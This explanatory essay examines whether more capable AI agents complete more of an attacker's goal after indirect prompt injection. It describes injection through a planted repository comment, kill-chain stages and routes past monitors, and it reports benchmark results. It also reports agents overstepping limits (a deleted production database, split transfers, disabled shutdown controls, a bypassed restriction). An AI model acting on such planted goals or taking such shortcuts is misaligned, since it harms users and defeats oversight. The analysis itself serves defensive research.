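# Does a more resourceful AI agent do more damage once its goal has been hijacked?

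## What is a hijacked goal, and when is a compromise only partial?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can browse the web, run commands, edit files and send messages. Much of what an agent reads while it works comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that reads them carries them out as though its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) introduced the idea and tried it on early products such as Bing's chatbot. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls this attack "agent hijacking". The injected objective is the task in the planted instructions, and a hijacked agent is one that has begun to act on them.

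A useful agent keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, but its skill at finding ways around obstacles might also let it do more damage once an outsider has planted a goal in it. The question is whether resourcefulness turns compromises that would have stalled partway into complete ones.

### How an agent works

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to summarise the open issues in a code repository, meaning the bug reports and requests that people have filed there. The project is public, so anyone can comment on an issue. One stranger's comment contains an instruction to send out the project's access keys, the secret codes with which the project's programs log in to other services. (The case is invented.)

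In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes each step of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The assistant in the example would work in much the same way. The software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In the example, it requests the list of open issues. The harness fetches the list, appends it to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which can then request the comments on the first issue. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a final answer to the programmer.

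The model has no direct access to the repository. It sends requests to the harness, which can carry them out, refuse them, or check with the programmer first. These checks may not cover every tool. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox (a set of limits on which files and networks a command may use) covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

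After the harness fetches the stranger's comment, the model receives it in the prompt on every later pass, along with the programmer's request, unless the harness condenses the history to save space.

Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists the environment as another part of an agent, in addition to the model, harness and tools. The environment is where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can access from there. The same agent can do different things, and cause different harm, on a company laptop inside the company's network than on a personal phone. An agent's reach is all the data, accounts and systems it can affect with the permissions it has or can obtain.

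### Why a comment can pass for a command

The harness labels each piece of the prompt with a role, which shows the model where the text came from. In Codex, system and developer instructions take priority over the user's. Tool output usually has its own label too. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), that label is supposed to mark text as outside content that the model can use but should never obey.

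The label is just more text in the same stream. Training teaches the model to give some labels more weight than others, but nothing outside the model enforces this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to the way a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. That process does not itself distinguish data from instructions. Ye and colleagues go further and argue that models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, so a model can treat a comment that sounds like a user's order as having a user's authority, whatever its label.

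Older technologies had a similar flaw and got rid of it. Telephone exchanges once took their control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a 1980s standard that moved the signals to a separate channel. In databases, text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can now pass such text to the database in a way that prevents this. David C thinks there may never be an equally complete fix for language models, and prefers to call them "inherently confusable" deputies. In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges has tricked into using those privileges.

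Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would fail at much of its ordinary work. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it, but it can't tell from the email alone. Repositories are also full of text that an agent should take into account. A maintainer's comment that one issue duplicates another should change the agent's summary, and a project's guide for contributors consists entirely of instructions.

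Influence from outside text is therefore normal, so a definition of the attack has to specify which influence is illegitimate. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack as outside content gaining influence over the agent's behaviour when its source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent. The maintainer has some authority to say which issues are duplicates, but the stranger has no authority to ask for the keys.

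### Where the attack can stop

The stranger's attack has to get through a chain of steps to succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built around such a chain. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, and an attack won only if the assistant's search retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant then called the right tool with the right details. The organisers recorded each step separately, so they could see how far a partly successful attack got. The same chain, adapted to the repository and extended past the tool call, has six points at which an attack can end.

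1. The agent never reads the comment. Perhaps it works from the issue titles alone, or a filter removes the comment first.
2. The agent reads the comment and ignores it, or mentions it to the programmer as suspicious. The summary arrives as usual.
3. The comment diverts the agent, which starts working out where the project keeps its keys.
4. The agent takes a first step and gets stuck. It opens the file where it expects the keys and finds nothing, or it finds them and the harness blocks the outgoing message.
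5. The agent achieves the injected objective, and the keys reach the stranger.
6. The stranger ends up with more than the comment asked for.

A hijack begins when the agent is diverted. The compromise is partial while the agent has achieved none or only part of the injected objective. In the example, this includes an agent that has started looking for the keys, one that is stuck with an empty file or a blocked message, and one that has sent out two of the five keys.

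Partial compromises are easy to miss if one looks only at the end result. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents under attack, checks the user task and the injection task separately, so a run can fail at both. In such a run, the agent gives neither the summary to the programmer nor the keys to the stranger. Most benchmark measures, which a later section discusses, count this as a failed attack, even though the stranger's text controlled the agent for a while.

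A partial compromise can still do harm. If an agent follows a stranger's instruction to wipe a repository but only gets halfway, half the repository is still gone. Whether a compromise is partial depends on what the attacker asked for. Stealing one key is a partial success if the attacker asked for all of them, but a complete success if the attacker asked for only one.

Total loss is the outcome in which the attacker gets everything the agent could reach, including things the agent had no access to at the start. An attack can achieve its objective and still fall far short of total loss. If the keys open only a test server, the stranger gets everything requested in the comment but little else. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow. Total loss can be worse than that, because the agent may end up using tools it didn't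 start with.

The stranger could get more than the comment asked for in two ways. First, the stranger could log in with the keys and take whatever they open. This needs no further work from the agent, so the loss would be the same however capable the agent was. Second, the stranger could act through the agent after it picks up access it did not have before. Sotiropoulos (2026) gives an example of how access can spread in *Agentic Security*, a presentation on the security organisation OWASP's ranking of the ten leading risks of agents. A coding assistant holds a powerful credential for a company's repositories, and the credential leaks to a second agent during a handover. An attacker who can reach the second agent can then delete a private repository or make it public.

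*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) maps this longer route in seven steps, modeled on the chains security analysts use for conventional attacks. The steps after the injection include gaining privileges, surveying the system, persisting in the agent's memory after the session ends, and spreading to other systems and users. Real attackers may skip or merge steps. The six points above can also merge, since an agent with the right tool might find the keys and send them off in a single command.

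### What resourcefulness consists of

Resourcefulness is an agent's ability and readiness to find another route to its goal when the first one fails. Anthropic's guide gives a mild example. An assistant is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The assistant realizes it doesn't know the cap and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The user agrees, and the assistant fetches it and continues.

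Resourcefulness involves skill, persistence and initiative, and an agent can have some of these without the others. Skill is being able to carry out a step, or to see why a step failed. If the comment diverts the repository assistant and the file where it expects the keys is empty, a skilled agent can infer from the project's documentation where the keys are now. Persistence is carrying on after a failure. If the harness blocks the outgoing message, a persistent agent looks for another way to deliver the keys instead of reporting that it couldn't. Initiative is taking steps that nobody spelled out. The comment mentions only keys and an address, so an agent without access to the keys shows initiative if it thinks of asking another agent that has access.

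Persistence and skill don't always go together in an agent. A persistent agent with little skill may send the same blocked message forty times, while a more skilled one that gives up easily may see exactly what is wrong but try nothing further.

An agent's persistence comes only partly from the model. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of how agents fail, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include repetition in their definition of an agent: it acts, observes, revises its plan and repeats until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. A harness that stops the agent after twenty tool calls makes it less persistent without changing the model.

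In the hotel case, the assistant also asked before acting, which resourcefulness alone does not guarantee. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations rather than proceed on an assumption. If a hijacked agent kept this habit, the attack would very likely fail, because asking the programmer whether to send the keys to an unknown address would reveal the stranger's request.

### Bad goals that no outsider planted

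If the programmer asks the assistant to steal another project's keys, the assistant has not been hijacked, because the request comes from the person it serves. It has to refuse that request because of what it asks for, whereas with the stranger's comment it has to notice that the request didn't come from the programmer. Ye and colleagues make the same distinction between chat jailbreaks, which arrive in a user's own messages, and agent hijacking, which arrives through tool output.

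An overreaching agent is still working for its user, but it does more than the user allowed. For example, the assistant is asked for a summary, decides that the list of issues is too long, and closes forty of the older ones. Sotiropoulos puts such cases in a separate category, "rogue agents", and cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. However, the category also includes agents that have gone astray after repeated injections.

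An agent can also learn the wrong goal in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It pursues a stand-in that matched the intended goal during training but no longer matches it in use. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends spam to maximise email responses. A repository assistant whose training had rewarded short lists of issues might close issues too, and nobody could tell from that action alone whether it had overreached or had learned the wrong goal.

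Overreach and mislearned goals are still relevant to hijacking, because an agent needs the same skill, persistence and initiative to get past an obstacle wherever its goal came from. Incidents in which no attacker planted the goal, such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, can therefore show what ways around an obstacle an agent can find.

We can't tell from accidents how easily an outsider could have planted the goal, or whether the agent would have worked as hard for an outsider. There is some reason to doubt that it would. If a programmer asks for a summary and a comment tells the agent to send away secret keys, each obstacle sends the agent back through the loop with both instructions in the prompt, giving it another chance to return to the summary. Such an order also looks more suspicious than most of what users ask for. The damage is also of a different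 kind, because an agent that deletes a database by mistake doesn't give anything to anyone.

Such incidents are not a worst case, though, because an agent that overreaches has no attacker to help it when it gets stuck. An attacker may be able to send a hijacked agent further instructions that get it past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* lists sending these instructions as a step called command and control.

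## Why would a better problem-solver do more harm with the same planted goal?

Suppose the stranger's comment hijacks two assistants, and both find that the file where the keys should be is empty. The first reports that it couldn't finish. Only the second keeps looking until it finds the keys, so the stranger gets them from that hijack alone.

The argument that this will tend to happen has five steps.

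1. A hijacked agent applies its general problem-solving to the injected objective.
2. Obstacles that stop a weak agent often have ways round them.
3. Capable agents find these ways more often and try more of them.
4. Some means, such as access, credentials and continued operation, serve almost any objective.
5. So the same hijack costs more when the agent is more capable.

It helps to split the expected loss from an attack into three factors:

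expected loss = chance of hijack × completion rate given hijack × harm per completed objective

The claims about obstacles concern the completion rate. The claim about access concerns both the completion rate and the harm, since a credential the agent picks up on the way may give it access to things the comment never mentioned. The argument doesn't cover the chance of hijack, because it compares two agents that have already been hijacked. The formula also leaves out the harm from hijacks that stall, such as a half-wiped repository.

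### Does the skill carry over to a stranger's goal?

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a philosophical paper about machines far more intelligent than people, gives a general reason to think so. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any goal. The repository assistant, for example, can use its knowledge of where projects keep their secrets just as well for the stranger as for the programmer.

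The thesis is about which combinations are possible, though, and a language model isn't just a planner that pursues whatever goal it is given. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents have several goals at once and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank. A hijacked assistant still has the programmer's request in its prompt, and it may have been trained not to leak secrets. Either could reduce the effort it puts into finding the keys.

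This objection is strongest when the agent notices a conflict, which it often won't. If a model can mistake a stranger's comment for the user's own order, as Ye and colleagues argue, it will work on that order as diligently as usual, without weighing the stranger's wishes against the programmer's. It may put less effort into an order that looks suspicious, such as one to send keys to an unknown address. So the first step of the argument is safest in a weaker form, that a hijacked agent applies some of its problem-solving to the injected objective, and applies more when the objective looks more ordinary.

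Early theorists considered planted goals and expected capable systems to resist them. In a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that takes a suggestion from a "malicious arsonist agent" and ends up with the goal of burning books. He concludes in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a rational system will guard its goals closely, because a system whose goals have changed will work against the old ones. Bostrom makes the same prediction. If today's agents guarded their goals this way, greater capability would make hijacking less likely while raising the completion rate. But a language-model agent rereads its task from the prompt on every pass through the loop, and it has no separate, protected record of the goal to check the prompt against.

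### Ways round an obstacle

Omohundro also said in the talk that if people put barriers around a capable system to stop it from changing its own code, and the change would serve its goals, the system will treat the barriers "as problems to solve". Omohundro was talking about self-improving machines that did not exist, but a much simpler case occurred in a simulated bank. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open-weight models a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums to get under it. In one of their examples, a model with no tools refused a request to move $2,000. With a working transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, which respected the limit but broke the rule against splitting. No attacker was involved, and both models are old and fairly weak.

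Obstacles often have ways round them, but some have none. Cleverness won't help if the keys are on a machine that the assistant can't reach, or if the assistant's computer has no network connection. Engineers can build barriers like these on purpose, and have good reason to. But a designed barrier stops only the routes that its designer thought of, and Bostrom warns that a capable agent may think of ways that don't readily occur to us. Most of what stops a weak agent was also never meant as a barrier. Empty files, outdated passwords and crashed programs tend to have legitimate ways round them, and people want resourceful agents because they can find those ways.

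A few more attempts at each barrier can make a diverted assistant much more likely to reach the stranger's objective. Suppose four barriers stand in the way, and any single route past a barrier works with probability 0.3. An assistant that tries one route at each barrier, and gives up if it fails, gets past all four with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If it can try up to five independent routes at each barrier, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. It then passes each barrier with probability of about 0.83, and all four with probability (1 − 0.7⁵)⁴, or about 48%.

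Persistence alone makes success 59 times as likely, even though each try still works with probability 0.3. An assistant that tries up to five times at each barrier is 2.8 times as likely to get past it as one that tries once, and that advantage multiplies over four barriers. Skill has a similar effect. If each route works with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the assistant that tries once per barrier succeeds 13% of the time, and the one that tries up to five times succeeds 96% of the time.

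Each extra try is also another chance to be caught. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each try and ends the session when it does, even if the try would have worked. The persistent assistant's chance of success then falls from 48% to about 30%. If the monitor has a 20% chance of catching each try, it falls to about 7%. The drop is large because the persistent assistant's successful runs take about nine tries on average without a monitor, compared with four for the other assistant. Even so, with the stricter monitor, the persistent assistant is still about 21 times as likely to succeed, since the other assistant's chance has dropped to 0.3%.

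This calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the assistant lacks permission to read the keys, opening the file with five different programs will fail five times for the same reason. Five routes that always succeed or fail together are worth only one, and if every barrier is like this, the persistent assistant's chance of success falls back to 0.8%. If only one of the four barriers is like this, its chance is about 17%, which is lower than the 30% it has under the monitor that catches one try in twenty. A single barrier with no way around it reduces the chance to zero, however weak the other three are.

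Real agents will not match these numbers because their chance of success changes from one try to the next. It rises as they learn from failed tries, but it also falls as they run out of promising routes, since they try those first.

The calculation applies only to an agent that makes the extra tries. A capable agent might not, because a developer can train a strong model to stop and report when something blocks it. But developers also have a commercial reason to make models persistent, since users want their work finished. In 2026, OpenAI reported, in an account quoted on the blog thezvi, that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods got past a restriction where earlier, less persistent models had given up.

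### Stronger agents with the wrong target

Before language-model agents were common, researchers had tested what happens when a stronger agent pursues the wrong goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. They built nine rewards that only approximated what a designer would want, across four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then made the agents more powerful, mostly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger, and compared how the agents scored on the faulty reward and on the true one.

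In one of the traffic simulations, the true aim was to keep commutes short, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway by slowing the others slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Highway traffic then moved faster, which raised the reward, but the stopped car never finished its commute. Five of the nine faulty rewards lowered the true reward. In four of these, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability, so watching the smaller agents would have given a designer little warning.

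This is the best early evidence that more ability can mean more harm with the goal held fixed. It differs considerably from a hijack, though, because these agents learned the wrong goal over a whole course of training, whereas the repository assistant meets it in one comment. With the other four rewards, stronger agents did no extra damage, since what the designers rewarded still overlapped with what they wanted. Among Riverraid agents rewarded for surviving without shooting, for instance, larger ones survived longer and so also scored more points. Designers try to create that kind of overlap, but a thief planting a goal has no reason to. Real cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward have also been mostly harmless, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the typical result as benign but unintended behaviour.

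A more serious challenge is that capable agents may not pursue wrong goals steadily enough to do what the argument predicts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing nothing consistent at all. Suppose an agent attempts one task thirty times. If it goes wrong in the same way every time, the error is bias. If it goes wrong in a different way every time, the error is variance. The two add up:

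error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when all the failures are alike, to 1, when they have no pattern. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the more incoherent their failures became. This wasn't only because harder tasks take longer. Within a single task, runs with more actions than usual also failed less coherently than shorter ones, although their scores were about the same. Larger Qwen3 models failed more coherently than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherently on the hardest, though the second result was less clear. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look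 more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

If this carries over to hijacked agents, the long searches that a more resourceful agent can carry out are also the ones in which it is most likely to lose track of the planted goal. An assistant forty steps into a search for the keys might be tidying the documentation for no apparent reason.

But incoherence measures the share of errors that are random, not the number of errors. A model can make far fewer mistakes than its predecessor while a larger share of them are random, and an attacker cares mainly about the number. A second try can also fix a random failure. An agent whose failures are mostly variance is making something like independent tries at the four barriers, so persistence helps it, while an agent whose failures are mostly bias keeps failing at the same barrier. Hägele and colleagues find that averaging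 over many attempts reduces variance, though they note that this is impractical for agents acting in the world, where a bad step often can't be undone. That limit matters less for an objective like stealing keys, because a failed search usually changes nothing and the agent can easily tell whether it has the keys.

Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for a case that resembles a hijack. Their tasks had well-specified goals, but they worry that when a goal is badly specified, the error it causes would come to dominate, because other kinds of error shrink as models improve. A planted instruction, like a faulty reward, replaces the user's goal with a wrong one. On that reading, better models would pursue the planted goal with fewer mistakes. The measurements come from 2025 models, so they can't establish how long an agent of late 2026 stays on course.

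### Why access helps with almost any goal

The idea that some means serve almost any goal is older than language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in the talk is a chess-playing robot. It will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to acquire resources, because having more resources makes almost any goal easier to reach.

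Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some intermediate goals make success more likely for many different final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, gaining resources and improving one's own abilities. For a software agent, the nearest equivalents are running time, permissions and credentials.

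Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. They use a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each state pays some reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much the agent cares about later rewards. At 0 it looks only one step ahead, and close to 1 it cares about the far future almost as much as about the next step. They define the power of a state *s* as

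POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V* is the most reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E averages over many possible reward functions, or goals, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. Power is therefore roughly how well an agent could do from *s*, on average, across the goals it might be given.

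Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state, such as one that has been switched off, has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With ten such states to choose from, its power is 10/11. Each additional option increases the agent's power, but by less than the one before.

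Turner and colleagues then prove that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. They compare two actions, where the possible futures after the first include a copy of all those after the second, and the two sets of futures are suitably separate. For any goal, if its rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the first action is best in at least as many of the shuffles as the second. It follows that, for most goals, an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run does best by avoiding shutdown.

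The theorems cover only agents that act optimally, which no real agent does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later relaxed this assumption. It requires only that changing some setting, such as the goal, can switch the agent from one outcome to another, which rules out an agent that always picks the same outcome. An agent whose objective can be changed by a comment looks like a good candidate.

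The injected objective, though, may last only until the session ends. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future". Turner and colleagues also note that, when rewards are random, an agent with a discount rate of 0 is no more likely to head for the larger set of options. Sending five keys to an address might take a dozen steps. During those steps, the assistant has a reason to keep running and to get whatever permission the next step needs, but no reason to store up access for next year. Bostrom points out that even a goal as limited as making 32 paperclips could lead to endless acquisition, because the agent could always use more resources to check its count again. That holds only if the agent loses nothing by checking, and in a harness that limits the number of steps, each check uses some of them up.

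A short-lived goal supports only a short-lived form of convergence, in which the agent acquires access because its current task needs it. That may be enough for a hijack. An attacker can also write a goal that never ends, such as obtaining every new key the project ever creates, and then the agent again has reason to stay in place.

Thorstad objects to the whole line of argument because showing that power would help an agent reach its goals doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. The theorems count goals, which is of little help in predicting what an agent with one particular set of goals will do. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Entering that network now gives the agent the most options, so the theorem implies that most goals favour doing so. Either the shutdown problem is very easy to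 solve, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may have little predictive use.

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, but a hijacked agent can do serious damage with far less power, and one extra credential may be enough. We also don't need to count how many goals more access would serve, because the attacker has already picked one. If that goal is stealing keys, more access would obviously help. Thorstad's objection still applies in one respect, which is the doubt about whether agents actually take the means that would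 help them.

AI models sometimes take a shortcut instead of following an approved procedure, and they do so more often when the shortcut is useful. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks. Each had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as using someone else's account or disabling a shutdown control. In most versions of the tasks, the rules forbade the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Where the rules forbade it, blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 points. Telling the model that the task was critical had no effect.

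More capable models weren't consistently more likely to take the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in roughly 17% of runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

These models were working for their users, and nobody had suggested the shortcut to them, but an attacker could. *SysAdmin* (2026), another test of power-seeking, found it in only 1.82% of tasks when models were left to themselves. That is probably an overestimate, since human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 positive judgments they checked. But power-seeking was easy to detect once the researchers explicitly directed the models towards such goals. An attacker can do the same by writing a request for access into the planted text. The argument then no longer depends on the agent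 realizing for itself that access would be useful, although an agent that does realize this can still surprise both the attacker and the user.

### What the same hijack costs

Suppose each of the two assistants has a 1% chance of falling for the comment, and a completed theft costs the project $100,000. With the completion rates from the four barriers and no monitor, the expected loss per attack is about $8 for the assistant that tries once at each barrier and $479 for the persistent one. The losses would be equal if the persistent assistant fell for the comment 59 times less often, or about once in 5,900 attacks. With the monitor that catches one try in five, 21 times less often would be enough. Unless the barriers are better than these, capable agents would have to be harder to fool by about that much to be safer overall.

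The harm from each completed objective may also be limited, as when the keys open only a test server. A more capable agent then does more harm only because it completes the objective more often, and that extra harm can't exceed the value of the test server.

Greater capability can raise the maximum damage in two ways. The agent may gain more access during the attack, and it can complete some hard objectives as well as the easy ones a weak agent manages. People tend to put the most obstacles around the things whose loss would hurt them most, so the objectives that only a capable agent can complete are likely to be the more damaging ones.

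## Do more capable agents finish more of what an attacker asks?

In 2024, more capable models did more of what attackers asked. Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models as agents in AgentDojo's four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They combined 97 user tasks with attackers' tasks from the same settings to make 629 attack cases. Cohere's Command R+ solved 25% of the user tasks without an attack and carried out the attacker's task in 1% of attack cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 69% of the user tasks and carried out the attacker's task in 48% of cases. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.7. Claude 3 Opus was the clearest exception, solving 67% of the user tasks but carrying out the attacker's task in 11% of cases.

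Part of the reason was that weak models failed at the attacker's task even after the planted text had hijacked them. Some of these tasks were too hard for strong models as well. One required the travel agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to someone else. GPT-4o never did both, though it often did one.

Researchers can't tell from AgentDojo's score how often hijacked agents bungled the attacker's task, because the score combines the chance of hijack with the completion rate given hijack, which are separate factors in the expected-loss formula. To separate them, researchers have to count attempts at the attacker's task as well as successes.

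### Often diverted, rarely finished

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, counted both for agents that browse the web. They ran working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker could do only what any user can, such as opening an issue or leaving a comment. The attacker had 21 goals. On GitLab, these included deleting the user's project, making the attacker a co-owner of it, and creating an access token and sending it out. On Reddit, they included changing the email address on the user's account and posting an insult. The researchers combined each goal with two ordinary user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and with two forms of planted text, which made 84 cases.

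After each run, a program checked the state of the site to see whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. Separately, GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had strayed from the user's task. The planted text diverted agents in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and its setup, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%.

The attacker's text diverted OpenAI's reasoning model o1 most often, in 72 of 84 cases (85.7%). o1 also finished the attacker's task most often, in 14 of the 84 cases (16.7%), or about 19% of the cases where it was diverted. The fairest comparison is with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which Evtimov and colleagues ran with the same browsing tools. The text diverted GPT-4o-mini 45 times, but it never finished the task. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which worked from screenshots and had to use a mouse, finished 3 of 45.

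*WASP* calls this "security by incompetence" in its abstract. The agent tries to do what the attacker wants, but the user escapes the worst harm because the agent is not capable enough to succeed. This protection is accidental, and it should wear off as developers make agents better at their ordinary work.

Lack of skill doesn't explain every unfinished attack, however. Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set of 21 attacks. In nearly half, its first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. In some of these runs it then got confused and clicked on unrelated things while still reasoning about the attacker's goal. In others it went back to the user's task. Those attacks didn't fail for lack of skill, and a more skilled agent might go back just as often. The gap between how many attacks divert an agent and how many it finishes is therefore an upper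 limit on what more skill could add.

### Attempts on a whole computer

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each agent worked on a simulated Ubuntu machine connected to copies of a file-sharing site, a forum and a messaging service. The user gave the agent a task, such as installing a program by following advice on one of these sites, where an attacker had planted text. Combining nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording produced 864 cases. The attacker's goal was to steal data, tamper with files or disrupt the computer's services.

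In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the planted text, which made it look safer than it was. Liao and colleagues therefore started every agent on that page in the main test. They ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. A script checked for success, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal. The last column below divides the success rate by the attempt rate.

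| Agent | Attempted | Succeeded | Succeeded, as a share of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| Operator, if the user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 65% |
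| Operator, if the user stops attacks when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% | 54% |

The two computer-use versions of Claude fit the argument about resourcefulness. The newer one attempted the attacker's goal less often than its predecessor but succeeded more often, because it completed 67% of what it attempted, up from 42%. The ordinary versions of the same two models show no such change, so this one case doesn't establish a trend.

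How often an agent completes an attack depends heavily on the attacker's goal, which averages over all the goals don't show. GPT-4o completed at least 95% of the tampering goals it attempted on each platform. Many of these took a single command, such as one that deletes a file. Stealing data took longer, because the agent had to find a file, extract its contents and get them to the attacker. On the file-sharing site and the forum, GPT-4o and the four versions of Claude attempted data theft in 43% to 88% of cases, but none completed it. On the messaging service, they attempted it more often and succeeded in 8% to 33% of cases. Liao and colleagues point out that getting the data to the attacker is easier there because messaging services are designed for sending data to people.

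They conclude that future agents may well be able to carry out such thefts. That is plausible, but the zeros may be due as much to lack of time as to lack of skill. Each run ended after ten steps. The agents could finish the user's task in that limit when nobody attacked them, but stealing a file takes extra steps, and the computer-use versions used theirs on single clicks and drags. The same agents might have finished some of the thefts with a longer limit.

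Attempts are also harder to count than successes. *RedTeamCUA*'s judge counted an attempt even if the agent only showed an intention to pursue the attacker's goal. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested another agent over 14,560 runs and had two judges score them. The judges nearly agreed on how many attacks fully succeeded (819 and 772), but the first found 298 cases of partial compliance and the second found 1,060. As a result, the agent completed 73% of hijacks by the first judge's count and 42% by the second's. Completion rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a difference of a few points within one benchmark means little.

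### Asking the user first

Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, had two checks that the others lacked. It asked the user to approve critical actions, and a separate detector paused it when it seemed to have encountered planted instructions. Liao and colleagues simulated two extreme users. The attack succeeded in 7.6% of cases when the user stopped it whenever either check gave them the chance, and in 30.9% when the user approved everything.

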